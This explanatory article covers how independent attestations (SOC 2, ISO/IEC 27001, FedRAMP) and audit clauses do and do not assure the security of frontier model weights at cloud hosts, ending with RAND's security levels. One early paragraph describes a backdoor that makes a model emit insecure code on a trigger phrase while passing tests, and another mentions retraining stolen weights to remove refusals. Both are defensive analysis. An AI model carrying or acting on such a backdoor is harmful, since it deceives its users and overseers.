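# Independent security attestation and audit clauses for clouds that host frontier AI models

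## Who hosts frontier AI models and why outsiders check the host

Frontier AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude, are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Most of their developers need more computing capacity than they own, so they rent it from another company, called the host. The host owns the machines on which the developer trains, stores or runs a model, or at least the building that houses them. The model's security therefore depends partly on people whom the developer did not hire and does not supervise. Developers customarily check on the host through attestations and audit clauses. An attestation is a signed opinion by an independent accountant on whether the host's statements about its security controls are fair. An audit clause is a term in the hosting contract that lets the customer examine the host, directly or through an agreed auditor.

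Some developers hardly face this problem, because they own large data centres. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* explains that Google and Meta have the money and credit to buy chips and build their own facilities, whereas younger companies like Anthropic and OpenAI have to rely on others. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion through 2045 to computing and chip deals that it largely cannot back out of, according to its prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public.

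### Model weights and three ways to harm them

A trained model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights. To answer a question, the computer converts the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in successive layers of arithmetic, and converts the result back into text. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the model's output. The rest of the model is software, most of which a competent rival could write. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on suitable chips without repeating the training.

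Copying a model costs very little compared with training one. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts Anthropic's spending on computing for training, research and internal use at $5.93 billion or more in the first half of 2026. That sum covers much more than one model, but any reasonable estimate of one model's share would still far exceed the cost of copying it. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

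Security engineers divide harms to data into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. For model weights, these correspond to copying the weights, altering them and interrupting access to them. A defence against one of these harms may not protect against another.

A thief who copies a model's files leaves the original in place and working, so the developer may not notice for months, if ever. The loss is also permanent, because the developer cannot recall the copy. The thief can then use the model outside the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

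An attacker who can write to the stored weights or the training data could alter a model without copying it. For example, they could make it produce subtly insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, while it behaves normally in every test. Limiting how much data may leave the building is a sensible precaution against copying, but it would not catch this attack, because nothing large has to leave.

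Interruption is the easiest of the three to notice. The attacker cuts the power, wipes the disks or locks the operators out. The service then stops, or a training run loses the work done since its last saved copy. Anthropic has warned investors that its other sites might not make up for the loss or serious disruption of a large facility, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

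A single attack can combine these kinds of damage. For example, a criminal might copy the weights, encrypt the developer's own set and demand a ransom. Restoring a backup would give the developer a working copy again but would not undo the theft. Other attacks fall outside these categories. A rival can send a model millions of questions and train an imitation on the answers without touching the weights, and stronger security at the host would not prevent this.

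As for who might try, Anthropic's prospectus names states and state-sponsored groups, insiders, and people who take a job under a false identity, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* recounts. Anthropic was describing threats to itself, but a host has employees and job applicants too. (RAND, an American research organisation, grades the protection of weights from SL1 to SL5 according to the attacker it can withstand.)

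### Kinds of host

The large general clouds (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Oracle) rent computing to businesses of every sort. They have run data centres for years, and an AI developer is one customer among a great many, though it may get a site to itself. Amazon's Rainier campus serves only to train and run Anthropic's models, according to Mint's *Explained*. Oracle runs the campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, and the two companies plan further sites with a total capacity of 4.5 gigawatts, as UA.News' *Oracle says OpenAI contract is fully funded* relates. (The industry measures data centres by the electric power they can draw. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

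Specialist AI clouds, or "neoclouds", rent out AI chips and little else. CoreWeave is among the best known. Its contracts with OpenAI grew in three steps over seven months to a total of up to about $22.4 billion by September 2025 (CoreWeave, 2025). The newest deals are of similar scale. TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts over six years, Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* in November 2026. Nscale agreed to provide Anthropic with 460 megawatts at a single campus, also for six years, according to *Reports* (Kobie, 2026).

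Landlords supply the land, building, power and cooling, and the tenant or its supplier brings the machines. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). Several landlords, including TeraWulf and Hut 8, used to mine cryptocurrency and already had sites with grid connections. Anthropic is moving further in this direction with a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners secure the property and power and manage the data centres. The programme is meant to make Anthropic less dependent on clouds that compete with it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

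Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus describes the company's hosts in unusual detail. The table follows the summary by Tom's Hardware and leaves out Broadcom and AMD, which supply hardware.

| Host | Kind | Amount | Term | When Anthropic may leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Rival AI developer with spare chips | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in early 2027 |
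| Google | General cloud | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only on Google's uncured material breach |
| Amazon | General cloud | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only on Amazon's uncured material breach |
| Microsoft | General cloud | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | On uncured material breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Specialist AI cloud | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | On missed delivery or availability targets, or uncured material breach |
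| Lambda | Specialist AI cloud | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | On missed delivery milestones or uncured material breach; most of the deal also lapses if Lambda cannot secure its building |

These sums mix minimums, ceilings and estimates, so they are not a ranking of the hosts by importance. The Indian Express gives a higher figure for Google, $121.3 billion.

SpaceX fits none of the usual categories. It owns the chips it rents to Anthropic, and its xAI division builds its own models. PitchBook (2026) pointed out to investors that this makes the host a direct competitor of its tenant. Lambda will itself be a tenant, and either side can cancel $34.9 billion of its contract if it fails to secure the lease on the facility in time. Such chains are common. CoreWeave (2026) reported more than 4.6 gigawatts of contracted power at the end of September 2026, against 1.7 gigawatts in use, and credited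 part of the growth to a wider "portfolio of providers". TensorWave had arranged to lease up to 650 megawatts from Fermi, a Texas landlord, but the deal ended when the parties missed their closing deadline, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*. A developer that signs with a specialist cloud may therefore have its weights stored in a building owned by a company it has no contract with.

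### Who secures what

Hosts and customers divide the work of security under an arrangement that the industry calls shared responsibility. The name is a little misleading, because most tasks belong to one side or the other rather than to both. Which side handles a task depends on the kind of service.

In a bare-metal rental, the developer gets whole physical machines with none of the host's software running on top. The host guards the building, keeps the power on, runs the outer network and maintains the firmware, the low-level software that starts a machine before its operating system loads. The developer does nearly everything else, including installing the operating system, encrypting the disks, deciding which of its engineers may log in, keeping the activity logs and running the programs that load the weights. If one of those engineers leaves a storage folder open to the internet, the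 developer is at fault, and even flawless security at the host would not have prevented it.

In a managed model service, the developer gives its weights to the host, which stores them, loads them onto its chips, runs the serving software and answers requests from the public. The host, rather than the developer, also manages the operating system, the logs and much of the access control. The developer still has to protect its own accounts and check that it delivered the right file.

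In July 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, widely used software that helps run AI programs in separate compartments on one machine. The flaw allowed a program to break out of its compartment. The Atlantic Council's policy brief *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* uses the case to show that a flaw in a popular component affects customers whichever cloud they use. A developer that rents bare-metal servers and installed the toolkit has to install the fix itself and can confirm that it did, but in a managed service the host has to install the fix, and the developer has to rely on the host's statement that it has done so.

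Developers commonly sell their models through the big clouds. Anthropic earned 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Mint. In such a sale, the cloud may handle the order and billing while the developer runs the serving software, or the cloud may run that software too. A reader can tell which only from the technical arrangement.

A developer that leases space in a building and owns the chips there is responsible for more of the system, including the chips' firmware. The landlord is responsible only for doors, guards, power and cooling, but still has considerable control over the machines, because someone with a key to the hall can unplug a server, remove a disk or attach a device to a cable.

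### What the customer cannot see

Even a bare-metal customer, who has the most control, cannot see everything the host does. It does not know whom the host hires or how carefully the host vets them. It ordinarily cannot read the firmware beneath its operating system, and if someone has tampered with that firmware, software running on top of it may wrongly report no problem. It is also not on site at night to see who handles the servers. A customer using a managed service has the same limits and also cannot see into the host's software or what its administrators do. The developer's customers and regulators are even further removed, since they usually have no contract with the host.

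A cloud host has reasons to say little when asked about its own security. The Atlantic Council found that clouds do not comprehensively disclose flaws they can fix without any action by the customer. Microsoft and Google said in 2024 that they would list critical flaws in the public register of vulnerabilities, but each company decides which flaws are critical. Companies can also refuse to acknowledge an incident where no rule compels them to, and the Council's brief cites Oracle's communications about one in May 2025 as an example.

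Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power to Anthropic, resell its Claude models and compete with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* sets out. Anthropic told investors that these suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and its computing needs, according to Forlini. This is a concern about commercial intelligence and does not clearly suggest that Anthropic suspects theft. Still, such rivalry may make a developer hesitate to show a host exactly how it protects its models, and may make a host hesitate to let a competitor's staff walk through its data centres.

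A new host may have little security record for outsiders to examine. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* that Anthropic signed a six-year, $10 billion contract in August 2026 with Volta, a cloud company that had launched about a week earlier. Volta may be excellent at security, but it can hardly have had much of a record by then. The Atlantic Council thinks that newer AI clouds may lack the mature security operations of the large ones, and that a shortage of chips may lead buyers to put speed ahead of security requirements. Both are judgements about incentives, and the Council's brief contains no count of breaches to support them.

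Anthropic cannot switch hosts as easily as buyers in many markets can switch suppliers, so threatening to leave is a weak substitute for inspecting a host's security. Most of the contracts in the table bind Anthropic for years unless the host commits a material breach and fails to cure it, and mediocre security may not amount to a material breach. The exception is the SpaceX contract, which Anthropic can end with 90 days' notice. But SpaceX can do the same, and PitchBook estimated in June 2026 that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

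Developers have bargaining power before they sign a contract, because a customer worth tens of billions of dollars can ask for a great deal. Anthropic, for example, already helps design data centres that other companies will build and operate, The Indian Express reports. Knowing a data centre's layout is useful, but it doesn't show who entered the hall on a given night or whether the host's technicians followed their own rules. For that, the developer needs one of three kinds of evidence.

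A host can select and pay an outside auditor to produce a document such as a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which gives many customers the same conclusion. A customer can also send its own staff, or an auditor it has agreed on with the host, to inspect records and premises directly, as far as the contract allows. With hardware attestation, a chip produces a cryptographically signed statement of the firmware and software it is running, which the customer's computers can check before they release the model weights to that machine.

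## How an independent security attestation is produced and what it claims

How far a host's statements about its own security can be trusted depends largely on who signed them. In a self-assessment, the host fills in a questionnaire or writes a security white paper, and nobody outside the host checks it. An attestation is backed by an independent accountant's signed opinion. For a certification, an accredited body audits the host's management system against a standard and issues a certificate. An authorization is a government body's decision that a cloud service may hold its data, and the official who signs it accepts the remaining risk. US agencies make that decision with the help of FedRAMP, the federal programme for vetting cloud services.

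| | Who signs | Criteria | Period | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The host | Whatever the host chooses | Usually the day of signing | Anyone the host likes |
| Attestation (SOC 2) | Independent accountant | Criteria of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants | One day, or several months | Customers, prospects and regulators who understand such reports |
| Certification (ISO/IEC 27001) | Accredited certification body | The standard | Three years, with yearly checks | Anyone may see the certificate; the audit report stays with the host |
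| Authorization (US agency) | Senior official of the agency | Federal security requirements and the agency's own view of risk | Until the agency withdraws or replaces it | Chiefly the agency |

The label "SOC 2" is easy to misuse. In Linford & Company's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, an auditor recalls reading a supplier's "SOC 2" that contained a system description, a list of controls and an assertion by management, but no opinion signed by an accountant, which made it a self-assessment. arc42's *SOC 2* points out that a host also cannot be "SOC 2 certified", because the examination produces a report rather than a certificate.

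The word "audit" is also used loosely. An accountant can carry out a full examination, or a review, which takes less work and supports a weaker conclusion. The accountant can also perform agreed-upon procedures, running tests that the client has accepted and listing the results without an opinion. The Center for Audit Quality, or CAQ (2022), which represents American audit firms, notes that the parties to a contract may settle for agreed-upon procedures even where the contract uses the word "audit".

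### From SAS 70 to SOC 2

SOC 2 descends from a standard for auditing company accounts. Many companies hand their payroll or claims processing to an outside firm, and their auditors need to know whether that firm's figures are reliable. In 1992 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70), which let one auditor examine the outside firm and write a report that all its customers' auditors could use. Data-centre and software companies later began to show SAS 70 reports to customers as proof of security. The reports were poorly suited to this because SAS 70 contained no security criteria and each company set its own control objectives.

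In 2011 the AICPA replaced these reports with a family called System and Organization Controls, or SOC. SOC 1 kept the old purpose. Blanco-Best (2022) lists its readers as the service company's management, its customers and the auditors of those customers' accounts. For SOC 2, an accountant judges security and related matters against criteria that the AICPA sets. SOC 3 is a short version for the public. According to the Journal of Accountancy, it contains management's assertion, a brief system description and the accountant's opinion, whereas a SOC 2 report also includes the individual tests and their results.

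The criteria change slowly. The current trust services criteria, which apply to the controls, date from 2017, and the description criteria, which apply to the host's account of its system, date from 2018 (EY, 2022). In 2022 the AICPA kept the trust services criteria unchanged and revised only the "points of focus", the explanatory hints under each one. A host that rents out the AI chips of 2026 is therefore assessed against criteria written before ChatGPT was released.

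### The examination, step by step

Hosts normally share a SOC 2 report only under a confidentiality agreement. ANS Group, a cloud and data-centre company in Manchester, has put its report on its website, although the pages are marked "Commercial in Confidence". ANS is far smaller than the hosts of frontier models, but its report, *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), follows the format that a large host's auditor would use.

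The attestation starts with an assertion by management. On 13 October 2025, ANS's general manager for security signed an assertion that the description of the system was accurate, that the controls were suitably designed, and that they operated effectively from August 2024 through July 2025. The auditor, A-LIGN Assurance, signed an opinion on the same three claims that day.

This is a Type 2 report because it makes a claim about how the controls operated over a period. A Type 1 report covers only the description and the design of the controls on a single day, so a host could get a good one even if it had installed its badge readers the week before. A very new host can get only a Type 1 report, because a Type 2 report needs months of records. Volta was about a week old when Anthropic signed with it, so it could hardly have had a Type 2 report.

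The system description covers what the service consists of, where its boundary runs and what the host has promised. Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) counts nine criteria for it and highlights two requirements that were new at the time, that the host disclose its principal service commitments and system incidents. ANS reported no significant incidents. Management is responsible for the description, although the auditor often drafts it for the host to review, according to Linford & Company.

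The commitments matter because the auditor judges whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company would keep them. ANS had promised, among other things, to limit users to the information their role requires and to encrypt customers' data. A host that promised never to let an unescorted technician near a customer's servers would give its auditor a harder task than one that promised "appropriate safeguards".

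The AICPA has five trust services categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 examination includes security, and management chooses which of the others to add, as Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria* explains. ANS chose security alone. That category already covers theft, alteration and destruction of information, so it bears on all three ways of harming model weights. Availability would add criteria on capacity, backups and recovery tests, and confidentiality would add criteria on identifying confidential information and destroying it when its retention period ends.

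Each category consists of criteria, and the host writes its own controls to meet them. It does not need a control for every point of focus. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, the test is whether the controls together materially meet the criterion. Two hosts can therefore get the same opinion even if only one searches technicians as they leave the hall.

The auditor then tests the controls. It can question staff, watch them work, inspect records and settings, or carry out the control again itself. The tests in the ANS Group report vary a good deal in depth. A-LIGN inspected the tickets for a sample of system changes to check that managers had approved them in advance. It looked at the settings and one example job to check that security patches ran on schedule. It read the policies and procedures to check that patches followed the company's standard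 change process, which shows that ANS had written down the right rule but not that its engineers followed it.

When a test finds a failure, the auditor records an exception. ANS requires its staff to acknowledge the employee handbook every year, and A-LIGN found that none of the 25 employees it sampled had done so. In a final part of the report that the auditor did not examine, management replied that gaps often occur because of sickness and maternity leave.

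### The opinion and reasonable assurance

An unqualified opinion means the auditor found management's claims fair in all material respects. A qualified opinion means the claims are fair except for a stated problem, such as a failure to cancel former employees' badges. An adverse opinion means the auditor found problems so serious and widespread that the claims are not fair. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion. According to CPA Academy, a qualified or adverse opinion must address the controls themselves, not just the host's assertion about them, so a host cannot soften a bad result by admitting the problem in its assertion.

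ANS received an unqualified opinion even though the handbook exception applied to three criteria. A-LIGN did not explain why, but other controls served the same criteria. For example, new employees had signed the handbook when they joined, and the auditor found no fault with that control. Most people would consider an unsigned handbook a small matter, but a customer who reads only the opinion would not learn about it. They would also miss an exception that mattered more to them than to the auditor.

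The opinion rests on reasonable assurance, which CAQ describes as high but not absolute. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026), an auditor of financial accounts must reach the same level, whereas a review gives only limited assurance. No standard defines "high" as a percentage. In a SOC 2 report, the phrase describes both the auditor's opinion and the controls. A-LIGN sought reasonable assurance that ANS's controls gave reasonable assurance that ANS would keep its commitments. A competent auditor can therefore sign an unqualified opinion on a host shortly before somebody breaks into it, even if both the auditor and the host were honest. A-LIGN warned that people can circumvent controls and that its conclusions may not hold in future.

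In February 2026, the AICPA proposed revisions that would make accountants assess the risk of fraud more thoroughly and examine more closely whether the information they use as evidence is reliable. Both changes would help against a host that gives its auditor false records. But the rules would apply only to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029, according to RSM's *Response Template for Exposure Draft of Proposed SSAE*, and that date assumes the AICPA finishes them by mid-2027.

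### Suppliers, customers and the gap between reports

Few hosts run everything themselves, and an audit can handle their suppliers in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the description covers the supplier's relevant controls, the supplier's management signs its own assertion, and the auditor tests those controls along with the host's. Under the carve-out method, the host names the supplier and lists the kinds of control it assumes the supplier has, but the auditor does not test them. Carve-outs are much more common because few suppliers want to let another company's auditor test their controls.

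ANS Group carved out Microsoft Azure, which provides part of its hosting. ANS assumed that Azure restricts entry to its data centres, reviews physical access every quarter and has security staff watching the site around the clock. A-LIGN did not check any of this. ANS monitors Azure by reading Azure's attestation reports and following outside communications such as customers' complaints.

Carve-outs can also form a chain. Suppose a developer rents chips from a specialist cloud, the cloud leases its data hall from a landlord, and the landlord hires a security firm. The cloud's auditor may carve out the landlord, and the landlord's auditor may carve out the security firm. The cloud and the landlord could then both show unqualified opinions even though no auditor had observed the guards at work. A careful developer would ask for every report in the chain, but it may have to rely on the cloud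 to pass on the landlord's report.

A-LIGN's opinion also holds only if customers run seven controls that ANS listed, known as complementary user entity controls. For instance, customers must tell ANS at once about compromised accounts, supply a list of the people who may approve configuration changes, and plan for a loss of service. A host's report may therefore remain accurate even if a thief uses a developer's stolen password to copy the developer's model weights.

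An attestation also covers only a past period. ANS's period ended on 31 July 2025, and the auditor signed 74 days later. If the next report kept to the same timetable, the newest tested evidence would be more than 14 months old the day before that report arrived. Hosts cover such intervals with a bridge letter, also called a gap letter, in which management states that it knows of no material change to its controls since the period ended. FedRAMP (2026) requires one, where applicable, from cloud companies that base an entry-level application on a SOC 2 report. A bridge letter often accompanies an attestation, but the auditor does not sign it, so a customer should give it no more weight than any other self-assessment.

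### What a clean sample shows

Auditors rarely check every instance of a control. For a control that operates many times a day, they commonly test 25 to 60 instances. Simple probability is enough to work out how much a clean result proves.

Suppose that a host should remove a departing employee's access within a day and that it fails to do so in a share *p* of cases. The chance that one randomly chosen case is fine is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* such cases are all fine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

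*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a sample contains no exceptions, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 11% for 25 cases and about 5% for 60. If the true rate were above the bound, a sample with no exceptions would occur less than one time in twenty. The true rate may well be zero, but with 10,000 removals a year, 25 clean cases are still consistent with about 1,100 failures. One exception among the 25 would raise the bound to about 18%.

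The same arithmetic can also give a lower bound on a failure rate. At ANS Group, none of the 25 sampled employees had acknowledged the handbook, so the 95% lower bound is about 89%. Sickness and maternity leave can't plausibly explain a rate that high. Either the annual acknowledgement had more or less lapsed, or the sample was not random. For tests that found no failures, such as the one on background checks, the auditor recorded only "a sample of new hires" without giving its size, so a reader cannot calculate a bound.

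The calculation assumes that the auditor picked cases at random from a complete list. But the host usually supplies the list, and a removal that nobody logged will not be on it. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but a broken script might fail for every employee who left in March and for nobody else. Finally, it assumes that the auditor recognises a failure when they see one.

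These assumptions are tolerable for forgetful managers and overworked technicians, who make mistakes more or less at random and do not hide them from the auditor. A determined attacker does not behave this way. If a bribed technician makes one improper visit among 10,000 entries to a hall, a sample of 25 entries has a 0.25% chance of including it and a sample of 60 has a 0.6% chance, provided the technician has not deleted the record.

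An attacker can also choose which control to try. Suppose that staff leave each of 100 doors unlocked 1% of the time, independently of one another. Most auditors would call that a good record, but at any moment there is a 63% chance that at least one door is unlocked, and an attacker who can try them all needs only one. Even a failure rate of zero would not show that the doors are secure, because a lock that staff close every time may still be easy to pick. The sample measures how often the host follows its procedure, not whether the procedure is designed well enough to stop a capable intruder.

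### ISO/IEC 27001 and its statement of applicability

Many hosts hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate as well as a SOC 2 report. The ISO standard sets requirements for an information security management system, which is the set of policies, risk assessments, responsibilities and reviews a company uses to manage its security. An annex to the current 2022 edition lists 93 controls, from background checks to secure disposal of equipment.

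The company first decides what the system will cover and assesses the risks within that scope. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary, explains why, and notes which are in place. The statement must also justify leaving out any control in the annex. A certification body reviews the documents, then audits how the system works in practice. If the company corrects any serious failings, the body issues a three-year certificate, makes a surveillance visit at least once a year, and carries out a fuller audit before renewal.

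A customer learns much less from the ISO certificate than from a SOC 2 report. The certificate usually runs to a page or two and states the scope and the version of the statement of applicability, but it lists no tests or exceptions. The scope needs careful reading, because a host might certify its head office and two older sites while the developer's model is hosted at a site the certificate doesn't cover. In its SOC 2 report, ANS Group describes its data-centre complex as "ISO-certified" without naming the standard at that point. ISO also publishes standards on quality and energy management, so a cautious customer would ask for the certificate and the statement of applicability. However, the ISO audit examines more directly whether managers notice and correct their own security problems, which should matter for a host that adds buildings every few months.

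ISO/IEC 27017 adapts this approach to clouds by giving guidance on applying general controls to cloud services. Its 2015 edition also adds seven controls, which include dividing responsibilities between the host and the customer, keeping customers' virtual machines apart, and removing a customer's data when the contract ends. The standard does not set requirements for a management system, so certification bodies normally assess it alongside ISO/IEC 27001.

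### FedRAMP and its automated route

The US government created FedRAMP in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to vet the same cloud service from scratch. Under its older route, called Rev5, an agency traditionally sponsors the cloud company's application. The company documents how it meets security controls from the fifth revision of a federal catalogue, and an independent assessor tests those controls. If the agency decides to use the service, it signs an authorization to operate.

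FedRAMP used to call its own approval an "authorization" as well. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* acknowledges that far too many people, inside and outside government, took this to mean that FedRAMP had accepted risk on behalf of every agency. Its Consolidated Rules for 2026 now call the approval a FedRAMP Certification. The assessors, formerly "third-party assessment organizations", are now called "independent assessors", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). A customer can conclude that a FedRAMP Certified host completed the vetting, but should ask separately which agencies have authorized it.

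FedRAMP is also replacing Rev5 with FedRAMP 20x. It will accept no new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027, but existing certifications will stay active until at least the end of 2028. Under 20x, a company must show that it achieves results called Key Security Indicators, such as restricting network traffic or logging changes, using automated, repeated checks as far as possible. The number of checks depends on the class of certification. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) lists opening dates for most classes.

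| Class | Former level | Automated checks per indicator in 20x | State of 20x in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None; entry level | Optional | Open since 3 August |
| B | Low | At least one, recommended | Open since 31 August |
| C | Moderate | At least two, required | Open since 31 August; first full certification announced on 2 November |
| D | High | At least four, required | Pilot in preparation |

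FedRAMP says its classes indicate the depth of information in a company's package, and that agencies are meant to judge the risk for themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the classes as levels of security, a reading FedRAMP rejects. A company can enter Class A with a SOC 2 Type 2 report from the past 12 months and answers to a limited set of FedRAMP's rules. An independent assessment under FedRAMP's own rules is optional. A Class A label may therefore add little to a SOC 2 report that the customer has already read.

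From Class B upwards, an applicant needs an independent assessment no more than three months old and a package it has checked itself within the past seven days. The assessors have two jobs, which FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) illustrates with a firewall. They verify that the company has set it to block traffic, as its documents claim, and then validate that the traffic is blocked. FedRAMP tells them to examine the technical measures, including the code where appropriate, and not just documents or screenshots. This is stricter than the instruction A-LIGN appears to have followed when it read ANS's patching policy.

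Automation also reduces the need for sampling. FedRAMP still allows samples where a full review would add little or is impossible, but it encourages assessors to use the complete results of automated checks. A program that inspects all 10,000 servers every hour will find the one with an open port, which a sample of 25 would almost certainly miss. FedRAMP's public list of certified services now also shows dependencies of the sort that a SOC 2 report handles by carve-out. Since 2 November 2026, each entry has had a tab for the outside services that the product relies on, with the FedRAMP Certified ones listed separately, according to FedRAMP's (2026) change log.

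FedRAMP overstates the reliability of a 20x package when it claims that the package "always accurately reflects the service's current status". The cloud company typically builds the checks, and a check finds only the faults its author thought of. FedRAMP's pilot for what is now Class C ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and drew 14 qualifying submissions. In its review of the pilot, FedRAMP (2026) reported that reviews went faster when assessors had read the code behind the checks, but that assessors were unsure how deeply they should test. A few months of full operation are not enough to show whether they have since settled on a common standard. Some controls will also be hard to automate. Software can confirm that every badge reader is online and that every entry matches a valid badge, but it cannot detect that a badge's owner has lent it to somebody else.

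## What standard attestations cover and omit in a frontier AI data centre

When a developer asks a host about security, the host will usually offer its SOC 2 report. If the auditor's opinion is unqualified, the developer may conclude that its model weights will be safe there. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The report covers the site and the service that the developer will use.
2. The criteria address the kind of attacker that the developer fears.
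3. The controls worked during the report period and still work.
4. The auditor would have found a serious failure if there had been one.
5. The developer has done its own share of the security work.

A developer that gives each of the five premises an independent 90% chance of being true should give only a 59% chance that all five are true. If any premise is false, the developer needs reassurance from a source other than the report, though the weights may still be safe.

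### A clean report and a newer building

Suppose a specialist AI cloud has a SOC 2 Type 2 report on security for July 2025 to June 2026, with an unqualified opinion. In August 2026, the cloud opens a cluster of 4,000 AI servers in a building it leases. In October, a developer rents the whole cluster as bare metal to serve its newest model to the public.

The auditor's tests cannot cover the new building, because the report period ended before it opened. The report still gives some evidence about controls that are often company-wide, such as background checks, approval of software changes and removal of leavers' accounts. A host that ran these well in June will probably run them well in October. Locks, cameras and network wiring are specific to each building, so good results at an older site are weak evidence about the new one, especially if a different landlord controls the doors.

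The attestation may also omit the service that the developer rents. A cloud that began by renting out virtual machines may have described only that service to its auditor. The host separates virtual machine tenants with software it controls, but a bare-metal tenant may be able to change the machine's firmware, so the host needs other controls to stop those changes from reaching the next tenant. If the system description does not mention bare metal, the developer should assume that nobody tested those controls.

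The host's auditor has probably carved the landlord's controls out of the audit. The developer can ask for the landlord's own report, but that may well predate the building too. A bridge letter would not help much either. If accurate, it would list the new site as a material change, which is a useful warning but not evidence that the site is secure.

This example is invented, but hosts are growing so fast that many developers are likely to face the same problem.

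### RAND's five security levels

The SOC 2 criteria do not specify an attacker. The auditor judges whether the host would keep its own commitments, and a promise to "prevent unauthorised access" does not distinguish an amateur from an intelligence agency. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), by contrast, sorts attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and defines a security level for each class. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government for the report.

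| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation, at most | Some of what RAND asks for at the data centre | Standard for government data that RAND cites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Guards at an ordinary cloud data centre | None |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Entry only with authorisation; a log of visitors | None |
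| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route; frequent searches for intruders and planted devices | NIST SP 800-171; CMMC 2.0 Level 3 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million | A separate room; no phones nearby; a physical limit on outgoing data | FedRAMP High |
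| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Several armed guards; nobody alone with the machines; frequent, meticulous inspection of devices | Protection equal to that for top-secret compartmented intelligence |

NIST SP 800-171 sets US requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information, and CMMC is the Defense Department's scheme for certifying its contractors. RAND puts insiders in the same class as million-dollar criminal operations because robust defence against either requires similar investment.

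RAND treats each of these standards as one measure among dozens. A host that met the FedRAMP High requirements would still need four independent layers of defence to reach SL4, each designed to hold even if all the others fail. Neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 27001 appears in the benchmarks, so a developer cannot use them to match a clean report to a security level. The controls in a typical SOC 2 report most resemble those at SL1 and SL2, but a host can write stronger ones, so the developer has to read the list of controls to find out.

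RAND accepts an ordinary cloud data centre as physically secure enough for SL2. At SL3, it wants the weights on machines that no other organisation uses, which the developer in the example gets by renting the whole cluster. At SL4, it doubts that any cloud's standard service could isolate the weights well enough, but thinks a more tailored service might. In 2024, it considered SL5 impossible with existing technology.

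The SL4 limit on outgoing data shows how far RAND's recommendations go beyond ordinary practice. RAND suggests limiting the combined capacity of all continuous connections out of the protected area to 5% of the weights' size per year. For a two-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3.2 kilobytes a second. Copying the whole model would take 20 years at that rate, compared with under three minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second data-centre link.

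The real margin is smaller than 20 years. RAND warns, in its discussion of a similar limit for SL3, that a thief could keep only four bits of each weight and might need only part of the model. If a quarter of a trillion weights were enough, the thief would need only 125 gigabytes, which could be taken out in 15 months. RAND therefore advises calculating such limits from an effective size at least ten times smaller than the model's actual size.

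A public service would also struggle to stay within such a limit. A cluster writing 10,000 answers at once, at 100 bytes a second each, would output about 300 times the 5% limit. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

The experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on how to stop states. Some believed that SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels above SL3 are therefore much less certain than they appear in the table.

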